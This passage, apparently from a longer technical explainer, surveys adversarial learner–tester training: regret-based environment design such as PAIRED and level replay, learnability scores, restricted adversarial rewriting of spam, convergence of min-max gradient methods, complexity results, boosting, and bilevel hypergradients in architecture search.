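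Most of the improvement therefore comes from the rest of the bilevel design, which has an advantage over the competing methods. Its outer problem trains $\theta$, nearly the whole network, on the validation data, which those methods use mainly for tuning. On a third dataset, of coloured digits, the validation set even contains the same rotated digits as the test set, yet the gain over group DRO was only three points. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set has no glasses either. LPT uses its held-out pictures to set far fewer values, just 224 architecture numbers.

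Shen and colleagues also built a version for data without group labels, in which a second network assigns each example to a group, not necessarily the correct one. It learns whatever grouping leads to good results in the worst validation group, much as LPT's creator learns which pictures make a useful test. With group labels on only 15% of the CelebA validation data, this version reached 76.7% in the worst group, ten points more than the best competing method.

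Their solver requires an inner problem that is convex in the part being trained and concave in the group weights, so they train only the last layer in it. LPT trains whole networks in its inner problems, so the solver and its guarantees don't extend to LPT.

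## How can a tester be kept from setting impossible tests?

A tester that is rewarded only when the learner fails gets the most reward by setting tests that nobody can pass. Such tests teach the learner nothing, because every attempt fails. The danger is limited when the tester chooses from a fixed bank of labelled pictures, because the impossible questions are mostly pictures with wrong labels, and LPT's meaningfulness term is meant to discourage choosing those. But a tester that builds its own tests can make any number of impossible ones.

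Researchers met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner practises in simulated environments such as mazes and a program generates the mazes. Each maze is called a level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that a tester trained to minimise the learner's score has an incentive to put the goal out of reach. They rewarded the tester for regret instead, which is the best achievable score minus the learner's score:

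$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the learner's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level, and $U$ is the average score.

Suppose the learner scores more the faster it reaches the goal of a maze. It solves an easy maze nine times in ten and a hard maze one time in four. A third maze has no route to the goal.

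| Maze | Best possible score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester that minimises the learner's score will pick an unsolvable maze over one that is hard but solvable. To prevent this, the tester can instead maximise regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score. It then picks the hard maze, where the learner has the most room to improve.

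The learner now looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest, known as the minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels. Policy A scores 0 in both, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A's regret in the first level is 100, and B's regret is never more than 1, so minimax regret favors B. Comparing their worst scores would favor A, even though it never achieves anything.

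Training on the average score can also favor a policy that fails in some levels. In a second example, one policy scores 75 in each of five levels, which counts as a success. Five other policies each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, for a higher average of 80. The first policy's regret is at most 25, while the others' reaches 100. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the gap between successes and failures is wider than the range of scores within either group.

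### PAIRED

Usually nobody knows the best achievable score. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second learner, the antagonist. Both learners attempt each level several times, and the estimate is

$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

The first term is the antagonist's best attempt, $\tau^A$, and the second is the main learner's average over its own attempts, $\tau^P$. The tester and the antagonist are both trained to raise the difference, and the main learner is trained to lower it. If a maze is unsolvable, both learners score 0 and the tester gets no reward. Quick solutions score more, so the tester gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main learner can't. Once the main learner masters that maze, the tester has to find a harder one.

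RHO-loss, from the previous section, also uses a second model to estimate what is achievable. Regret protects against wrong labels only if that second model hasn't trained on them, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and make it look achievable. This problem doesn't arise with walled-off goals, which no learner can reach.

Dennis and colleagues compared regret with pure minimax by having testers build mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The testers placed the learner, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the learner could see only a 5-by-5 window. The minimax version had no antagonist and rewarded the tester when the learner scored low. A third version placed everything at random. Five learners trained with each method then made ten attempts at human-designed mazes. The table gives the share of successful attempts on the two hardest.

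| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED failed to solve these mazes more often than it succeeded, but the other methods hardly ever solved them. The exact rates are uncertain because each method had only five training runs.

In a second experiment, the minimax tester made the task impossible. The learner controlled a simulated hopping robot, and the tester applied extra forces to its joints. Dennis and colleagues raised the tester's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax tester drove the learner's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's tester kept the task feasible, and the learner it trained coped better when the robot's mass and friction changed.

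Regret gives no guidance to a tester that starts out producing only impossible levels, because they all score zero. In another design Dennis and colleagues tried, the tester chose what to put in each of the 169 squares, in order. The longest routes that learners solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained tester's random choices mostly produced impossible mazes, so it never learned which changes would help.

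### Replaying levels

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports better results from a tester that selects levels instead of building them. In prioritised level replay (PLR), a generator makes levels at random, and the tester estimates the learner's regret on each and stores the highest-scoring ones to use again. This is close to LPT's arrangement, except that PLR keeps adding new levels to the bank. Regret estimates go out of date as the learner changes, so the chance of replaying a level also depends on the age of its estimate, as *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains.

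Ordinary PLR trains the learner on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues proposed training only on the replayed levels and using the random ones just to estimate regret. Their argument is that random levels pull the learner towards policies that do well on typical levels at the expense of the worst case. If a share $p$ of the training levels comes from a regret-maximising tester and the rest are random, then at equilibrium the learner's worst regret can exceed the best possible value by up to

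$$2\,(B^+-B^-)\,(1-p)$$

where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and half the levels random, this comes to 1, which is no guarantee at all. It falls to zero only when the learner trains on no random levels.

The change also helped in practice. In a car-racing game, the modified version did better than ordinary PLR on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, with half as many training updates. In mazes, both versions beat PAIRED's published results with less than a tenth of the training.

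PAIRED did badly at car racing. Its tester exploited differences between the two learners by choosing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The main learner drove poorly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler over time. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but random tracks still gave better results. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports raising PAIRED to about the level of the replay methods, partly by rewarding more varied behaviour.

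Replay has its own weakness, which is that the tester can't select a level that the generator never produces.

### Learning the wrong goal

Regret can also reveal that a learner has picked up the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that runs to the corner instead of looking for cheese loses at most 1% of the maximum average score, and ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. A tester that maximises regret would concentrate on the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

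Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. A learner trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score can still have the wrong goal if the levels that would reveal it make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the total. If training instead gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the learner scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels. This second result assumes that the learner can see the whole level and that the tester finds the worst case.

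In the experiments, training on random levels produced corner-seeking mice unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. With the regret-based testers, 1% was enough to prevent this. The strongest tester combined ACCEL, a version of replay that also makes small edits to stored levels, with a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. This tester largely prevented the problem in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing.

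With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than random training in one environment, where the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, so grabbing every key was a good habit. The levels that mattered most had many keys and few chests, because they showed that the habit was wrong. The tester underestimated regret on these levels because it treated the highest score so far on a level as the best possible one, and a mouse with the wrong habit rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce.

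In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues switched the same kinds of tester to minimising the learner's score. In the cheese environment, about 80% of the mazes in the tester's store were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of the mazes the generator normally produced. The learners did badly even on ordinary mazes. These testers only selected and edited random levels, so having the tester choose from a bank isn't enough to prevent impossible tests.

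### Estimating regret

The replay methods usually estimate regret from the learner's value function, a network that predicts the score the learner will get from its current position. One common estimate, MaxMC, subtracts this prediction from the learner's highest score so far on the level. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the attempt went better than predicted and ignores the moments when it went worse.

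*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate, but not with whether the robot solved a level only some of the time. Positive value loss was a little better, but so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the robot had mastered. The testers were avoiding impossible levels partly by choosing easy ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function predicted poorly because the robot could see so little of its surroundings.

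PAIRED's estimate has a different problem with noise. Suppose both learners solve a level with probability $p$, a solution scores 1, and the antagonist gets two attempts. Its best attempt averages $1-(1-p)^2$, so the estimated regret is

$$1-(1-p)^2-p=p(1-p)$$

This estimate is positive even though the antagonist is no better than the main learner. That's reasonable in a maze, because one success proves that the goal can be reached. If the score depends on a coin toss, however, the true regret is zero but the estimate is 0.25, so the tester would favour levels where scores vary by luck.

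### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues use the same expression, $p(1-p)$, as a learnability score in place of regret, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. The score is highest when the learner solves a level half the time and zero when the learner always or never solves it. They interpret $p$ as the chance that the learner gets a success to learn from, and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement.

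Sampling for learnability typically tries the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. Half of each training batch comes from these and half from new random levels, and the tester rebuilds the collection every 50 updates. Testing so many levels takes many extra attempts, so the method suits fast simulators.

To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each learner did worst, and retested it on those so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't affect the result. Learnability gave better worst-case results than the existing regret methods in robot navigation and in two kinds of grid world. For single-robot navigation, they also ran a tester that scored levels by failure rate, $1-p$, and received only solvable levels, which makes its score close to true regret. It did as well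 as learnability, but when it could choose from all levels, it did badly because it favoured unsolvable ones. So regret seems to be a good objective if the tester can measure it, but measuring it requires knowing which levels are solvable.

Adding a fourth maze to the earlier example shows where regret and learnability disagree.

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
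| Easy | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 25% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0 | 0 |

True regret ranks the third maze first, even though a learner that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from. Learnability leaves the maze out until practice on other mazes has made the learner good enough to solve it occasionally. That's sensible if difficulty rises gradually, but if the maze needs a skill that the others don't teach, the learner may never become able to solve it.

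Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* by adding a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes, the learner could reach the goal without using either. Learnability did poorly when the final test required the key. Mead and colleagues proposed a score that uses the whole attempt instead of just its outcome, comparing the learner's best prospects at any point, according to its value function, with the result that followed. A large drop suggests that the learner missed a chance to do better. Replay did much better on the key mazes with this score than with either of the older regret estimates.

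The new score can still be too high for an unsolvable maze if the value function is too optimistic. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved, which again excludes the third maze in the table. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses learnability, citing evidence that the older regret estimates track it poorly.

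Learnability is no better than PAIRED's estimate as a way to detect luck. A level decided by a coin toss gets the highest possible score because its success rate is one half. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic environments where the learner either succeeds or fails.

### When regret stops falling

Even perfectly measured regret can stop being useful. Suppose two mazes look identical to the learner, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A policy designed for either maze scores 1 on it, while a learner that can't tell them apart can average at most 0.5, so its regret on at least one of them will always be 0.5 or more. If a third maze has a regret of 0.4 that training could remove completely, a tester that always picks the maze with the highest regret will never choose it.

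*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that minimax regret guarantees only that regret on the other levels is no higher than on the levels where it is highest. Its remedy, ReMiDi, waits until the worst regret stops falling, then searches the remaining levels for the highest regret. It trains a policy for those levels, combines it with the earlier policies and repeats the process. In the example, ReMiDi would move on to the third maze.

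A tester may also seem stuck because the learner has lost some of its ability to learn. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied level replay in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, the tester kept prioritizing levels that the learner rarely solved, while the learner's network weights grew and its predictions became worse at ranking good and bad outcomes. Capping the weights and changing how the network predicted its score improved results with the same tester and amount of practice. This shows that changing the tester isn't the only way to restart progress, though it doesn't prove that the regret on those levels was reducible.

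### Limiting what the tester can change

Another way to prevent impossible tests is to start from real examples and restrict how far the tester can alter them. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, do this for a spam filter. The tester rewrites spam emails to get past the filter, and the learner trains the filter to catch the rewritten versions. Each rewritten email $X_i$ has to stay close to the original, $X_i^0$:

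$$d(X_i,X_i^0)\ge\delta$$

The function $d$ measures similarity, and $\delta$ is the minimum similarity allowed. Benfield and colleagues use a language model to convert each email into a list of numbers, then compare the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Benfield and colleagues give the example of a spam email saying that an account "has been compromised". A version saying that it "is in danger" gets past the filter and has a similarity to the original of 0.992. A string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735. The tester's loss, which it tries to lower, is 0.869 for the sensible rewrite and 0.443 for the random letters. An unrestricted tester would therefore choose the random letters, and the filter would train on emails that no spammer has a reason to send. Setting the minimum similarity, $\delta$, to 0.9 excludes them. In the experiments,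 the restricted version did better on average than existing methods.

$\delta$ is hard to choose. If it's too low, nonsensical tests get through, and if it's too high, the tester can't find anything new. Benfield and colleagues suggest measuring how much real spammers change their messages, or trying several values when that information isn't available.

Similarity also doesn't guarantee that a test is valid. Spam keeps its label when it is reworded, but changing one digit in an arithmetic question makes the old answer wrong. A tester that writes such questions needs a separate way to check the answers, such as running a program known to be correct.

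## Why can two opponents trained together fail to settle?

A learner and a tester that both keep improving may never reach a point where both stop changing. This is partly because the problem they are solving depends on which one chooses first. For example, the loss could be $(x-y)^2$, where the learner chooses $x$ and the tester chooses $y$, both between −1 and 1. The learner is trained to bring the two numbers close together, and the tester is trained to move them far apart.

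If the learner commits first, the tester picks whichever end of the range is farther away. The learner's best choice is then 0, which gives a loss of 1. If the tester commits first, the learner copies its number and the loss is 0:

$$\min_x\max_y\,(x-y)^2=1,\qquad \max_y\min_x\,(x-y)^2=0$$

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value can't exceed the min-max value.

Du and colleagues write LPT's objective as a max-min, in which the tester sets a test and the learner answers it. But they also want a learner that passes "however difficult" tests the tester creates, which is the stronger min-max requirement. Suppose the bank holds two kinds of picture, and the learner can use either of two architectures, each of which handles only a different kind. If the learner sees the test before choosing an architecture, it can pass any test made up of one kind, but if it has to choose first,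 it fails on the kind its architecture can't handle. Anyone who wants to use a single finished network needs the min-max guarantee.

It doesn't matter who chooses first if the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the tester's, and both choose from closed, bounded, convex ranges. The loss $(x-y)^2$ doesn't meet this condition because it is convex in both the learner's choice $x$ and the tester's choice $y$. Letting the tester choose at random fixes this. If it picks −1 and 1 with equal probability, the learner's best answer is 0 and the average loss is 1, whoever goes first.

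Selection weights can play the same role. In the one-number model from the beginning, the right answers were 0 and 1. If the tester goes first and has to pick one question, the loss is 0, because the learner gives the answer to that question. If the tester instead puts half the weight on each question, it forces a loss of 0.25, which is the min-max value.

LPT's tester also spreads its weight, but there is no such guarantee because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its architecture. The algorithm also doesn't really follow either order, since each model takes one small step in response to the other's latest position, and that step changes the other's optimization problem.

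### Chasing each other in circles

The standard example of opponents failing to settle is the loss $xy$, which the learner lowers by changing $x$ and the tester raises by changing $y$. The solution is $x=y=0$. If $y$ is positive, the learner lowers $x$. Once $x$ is negative, the tester lowers $y$, and once $y$ is negative, the learner raises $x$ again.

With simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, the updates are

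$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, a start at distance 1 reaches about 1.64 after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line back to the solution, so it starts on a circle around the solution and ends outside it. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With $\eta=0.01$, it takes 1,000 steps to go about as far round the solution as 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$, and the distance has then grown to 1.05.

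Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out how several changes to the steps affect this game. The simplest is to take turns, so that the tester responds to the learner's new $x$ instead of the old one. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant. From $x=1$, $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the distance always stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so the players neither spiral outward nor converge.

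Averaging the positions helps if they stay bounded. Each learner step subtracts $\eta y_t$ from $x$, so adding up $T$ steps gives the average of the tester's positions:

$$\bar y=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}$$

With alternating steps, the numerator never gets much above 2, so the average shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows. With simultaneous steps, $x_T$ swings more and more widely, and the average eventually grows too.

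Extragradient steps, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, make the positions themselves converge. Both players take a trial step, measure the slopes there, return to where they were and use those slopes for the real step. In this game, each real step multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any $\eta$ below 1. Each step needs two gradient calculations, although Gidel and colleagues give a version that reuses the previous trial's gradient.

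A stranger remedy is to have the players sometimes step backwards. In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), Shugart and Altschuler have the learner step forwards while the tester steps backwards, then swap the roles. A single step can move the players away from the solution, but each pair of steps multiplies their distance from it by $1-\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

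The table gives the distance from the solution for each method, starting from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$.

| Method | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Simultaneous steps, average position | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Alternating steps, average position | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Extragradient steps | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Forward and backward steps | 0.61 | 0.007 |

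The second row shows that short runs can be misleading. After 100 steps, averaging seems to have nearly solved the problem, but after 1,000 steps the average is farther from the solution than the starting point was.

Giving the players different learning rates doesn't help here. If the learner's rate is $\alpha$ and the tester's is $\beta$, each simultaneous step multiplies $\beta x^2+\alpha y^2$ by $1+\alpha\beta$, so this quantity grows as fast with rates of 1 and 0.01 as with two rates of 0.1. Shugart and Altschuler prove that no schedule of non-negative learning rates converges on this loss, even if the rates change over time.

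Adding some curvature does help. Suppose each player also has a small penalty for large values, so the loss becomes $xy+\tfrac{c}{2}x^2-\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$. Simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance by $(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2$. With $c$ and $\eta$ both at 0.1, this is 0.9901, and the players spiral inwards. Weight decay, a common penalty on large network weights, has a similar effect. However, it pulls the weights towards zero, which is the solution of this game but usually not of a real one.

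LPT's selection weights can't grow without limit, because they have to stay between 0 and 1, but limits of this kind don't stop the cycling. If $x$ and $y$ have to stay between −1 and 1, ordinary steps still make them cycle, now along the edges of the allowed square. In LPT, cycling would mean that the tester keeps returning to kinds of picture it has already used, while the architecture changes back and forth to match.

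### What would settling mean for a neural network?

A game is usually considered settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A loss as irregular as a neural network's may not have one. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $\sin(x+y)$, where the learner chooses $x$ to minimize the loss and the tester chooses $y$ to maximize it. The learner can improve everywhere except at the bottom of a wave, and the tester everywhere except at the top, so at least one of them can always improve.

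They propose a definition that respects the order of play. At a local minimax point, the tester can't improve by a small change, and the learner can't improve by a small change once the tester has had a chance to respond nearby. Their example is

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

At $x=y=0$, the learner could lower the loss by moving $x$ if $y$ stayed fixed, so this point isn't a Nash equilibrium. But the tester's best response to any $x$ is $y=2.5x$, which raises the loss to $5.25x^2$, so the learner is better off staying at $x=0$.

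In this game, whether the players settle depends on their relative learning rates. If both take tiny steps of equal size, they circle the solution, as with $xy$. They spiral in if the tester's steps are larger than the learner's, and out if they are smaller. Unlike in $xy$, the tester now has a peak to climb. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the tester's rate becomes very large compared with the learner's, the points where training can stably settle are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

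By symmetry, a much faster learner would push training towards the max-min problem. The relative speed of the two models therefore affects which problem they solve, regardless of the order of min and max in the written objective. LPT updates the learner's architecture and the test creator once each per round, which doesn't clearly favour either.

A local solution may also be a poor one. Jin and colleagues use $0.2xy-\cos y$ to show that the best point overall needn't be one where gradient steps stop. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1 and $y$ from $-2\pi$ to $2\pi$. The learner's safest choice is $x=0$, where the worst loss is 1. But if the tester is near $y=\pi$, gradient steps lower the learner's $x$ until it reaches −1. The tester, which only makes small changes, ends up near $y=2.9$ with a loss of 0.39. Training has settled and the learner appears to have improved, but a tester that jumped to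 around $y=-3.3$ would find a loss of 1.65.

A tester that searches every possible test avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues show that if the tester finds a nearly worst case every time, gradient descent on the learner converges, at least to a point where the worst-case loss is approximately level. With a fixed bank, the tester can find the hardest picture by measuring the learner's loss on all 25,000, though as in the earlier example, that picture may well be a mislabelled cat. A tester that invents its own tests can't search this way because it has no complete list to check.

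### How hard is the general problem?

Researchers have also asked whether any method can reliably find a point where both players settle. They mostly use a weak definition of such a point, called an approximate stationary point, where, judging by the slope of the loss, neither player can improve by more than some small $\varepsilon$. An approximate stationary point always exists if the players' choices are bounded and the loss is smooth. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) summarises how many times a method has to evaluate the loss or its slopes, with $d$ as the number of variables each player controls.

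| Learner's side | Tester's side | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Concave | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for a global solution |
| Not convex | Concave | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, for a local solution |
| Not convex | Not concave | Exponential in $d$ or $1/\varepsilon$ in the worst case |

The last row is their own result, from May 2026, which researchers had been working towards for years. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved a similar result in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), but only for players with joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may do. A learner's architecture doesn't restrict which pictures the tester may pick, so that proof didn't cover learner–tester training. In February 2025, *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*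 still described the general problem as "wide open".

A year later, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the case of separate constraints by proving it PPAD-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, including finding Nash equilibria. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) extended the result to losses whose terms multiply at most two variables together.

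Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that, even when each player controls only one number, a deterministic method needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ evaluations in the worst case to reach precision $\varepsilon$. Making the answer a hundred times more precise makes this minimum ten times larger.

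Two opponents trained together can fail to settle because no single quantity has to keep falling, whereas with a single player every small enough step lowers the loss, so training can't return to where it started. People often blame the instability on the irregular shape of neural networks' losses. Bernasconi and Castiglioni find this unsatisfactory, because gradient descent on an equally irregular loss finds a stationary point without much difficulty when there is only one player.

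These are worst-case results, though. The proofs build special losses that encode logic circuits or other puzzles, and these may be nothing like the loss of a network learning to recognise cats. They rule out a fast method that works on every smooth loss, but don't show that LPT fails to settle. The positive theorems don't show that it settles either, because LPT's learner and its test creator both fall in the last row of the table. LPT's nesting adds another difficulty. *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (Zhang and Yuan, 2026) analyses methods for problems that combine nesting with minimax, but there the minimax problem is on the inside, whereas LPT has it on the outside.

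For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Gidel and colleagues used averaging and extragradient-style steps to train image generators on CIFAR-10 and improved two standard quality scores by 4% to 6%. The gain is useful but far less dramatic than the difference between diverging and converging in the $xy$ game.

The theory is more encouraging when the tester is simpler. If the tester only divides weight among fixed examples or groups, as in group DRO, the objective is linear in those weights. Linear functions are concave, so the problem moves up to the middle row, provided the learner's loss is smooth. LPT's "difficulty only" tester nearly fits this case, except for the nesting. It also gave the worst results in the CIFAR-100 ablation, so making the problem easier to solve doesn't necessarily produce a better learner.

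### Repeated play

An older approach gives a guarantee without requiring the players to settle. They play many rounds, and at least one of them uses a no-regret method. Here, unlike in the maze experiments, regret means the gap between a player's average result and the average it would have got by making the same choice in every round, using the choice that turned out to be best overall. A no-regret method makes this gap shrink towards zero. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* presents a no-regret method that works against any opponent.

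Suppose the tester weights $N$ examples and, after each round, multiplies each weight by an exponential of the learner's loss on that example, much as Prompt-GDRO does with its bins. In round $t$, the tester uses weights $q_t$, which add up to 1, and the learner responds to them with the model $h_t$ that has the lowest weighted loss. Losses lie between 0 and 1. Let $v$ be the max-min value, which is the lowest weighted loss the learner can achieve when the tester chooses the hardest possible weighting.

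Since the learner answers each test as well as possible, its weighted loss is never more than $v$. And because the tester has little regret, always picking the same example $i$ couldn't have done much better than the weights it used. For every example $i$, this gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t,i)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_{t,j}\,\ell(h_t,j)+r_T\;\le\;v+r_T$$

where $r_T$ is the tester's average regret after $T$ rounds. The learner only ever answered tests it had already seen, but the collection of all its models, taken together, meets the stronger min-max demand. No example in the bank has an average loss much above $v$.

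The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* bound this regret by

$$r_T\le\frac{\ln N}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

For a bank of 25,000 examples, the bound is 0.15 after 1,000 rounds and 0.014 after 100,000. It holds even if the loss isn't convex in the learner's choice, but the learner must find the best response in every round. If its responses fall short of the best by up to 0.05, the bound rises by 0.05. LPT runs for about 19,500 rounds, but the learner takes only one small step towards the best response in each.

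The guarantee covers the average of the models and may not hold for the last one. In the example of two architectures that each handle one kind of picture, the learner keeps switching between them. Across all the rounds, it fails on each kind about half the time, which is the best possible result here. But in every round, including the last, the architecture it uses fails completely on one kind.

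If the loss is convex, averaging the models' adjustable numbers gives a single model that does at least as well as the collection does on average. Averaging also works in poker, where a strategy is a set of probabilities and an average of strategies is another strategy. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) mention in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that no-regret methods produced superhuman poker programs. They also prove that convergence can be faster when the players take turns updating. If the equilibrium uses every option at least sometimes, the averaged strategies' error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with the $1/\sqrt{T}$ known for simultaneous steps. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred. However, averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless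 network.

### Boosting

Boosting avoids that problem by keeping all the models and combining their votes. Each model is a simple classifier only somewhat better than guessing, but the combined vote is accurate. Freund and Schapire (1996) showed in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that boosting is a case of the repeated game above, which makes it an early form of learner–tester training. The tester moves weight towards the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, and the learner fits a new classifier to the reweighted examples.

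Suppose ten examples each have a weight of 0.1, and the first classifier gets three wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version of boosting, raises the weight of those three to 0.167 each and lowers the other seven to 0.071. The three mistakes now carry half the total weight, so the first classifier does no better than chance on the reweighted test, and the next one has to find something the first missed.

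The guarantee follows from the same inequality. If the learner can find a classifier with a weighted error of at most 40% for every possible weighting, then $v$ is at most 0.4. Once the tester's regret falls below 0.1, fewer than half the classifiers misclassify any given example, so a majority vote gets the entire bank right. By the bound above, this takes a little over 2,200 rounds for a bank of 25,000 examples.

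Mislabelled examples can break the assumption. If the bank contains the same picture twice with different labels, a tester can put half its weight on each copy, and no classifier can do better than 50%. Even if the assumption holds, a classifier that matches every label also reproduces any wrong ones. The guarantee covers only the examples in the bank, so accuracy on new ones needs a separate argument.

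LPT uses only the final architecture from its search, not an average or a vote, so if the two models are cycling, the result depends on when the search stops. Saving architectures from several points in the search and training a network from each would allow a vote, but with five architectures, both the final training and every later prediction would take about five times as much computation.

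## What goes wrong when one optimisation is nested inside another?

Even if LPT's search settles, it may settle on the wrong architecture. Changing the architecture changes what the weights will be after training, and LPT estimates this effect from a single training step.

To see what the estimate leaves out, let $a$ be the outer variable (such as the architecture), $w$ the inner one (the weights), $f$ the training loss and $F$ the loss on the test. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, derive the exact hypergradient from one fact, which is that the slope of the training loss is zero once training has finished. If $w^*(a)$ stands for the finished weights, then

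$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\big(a,w^*(a)\big)=0$$

This holds for every $a$. When $a$ changes a little, the weights must therefore move by exactly the amount that keeps the slope at zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}\,\frac{dw^*}{da}+\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial a}=0$$

Solving this for $dw^*/da$ and applying the chain rule to $F$ gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{da}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial a}$$

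The two terms are the direct and indirect parts described earlier. The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. For a million weights it has a trillion entries, too many to invert it in practice. DARTS and LPT replace the inverse with one number, the step size $\xi$.

### The cost of a single step

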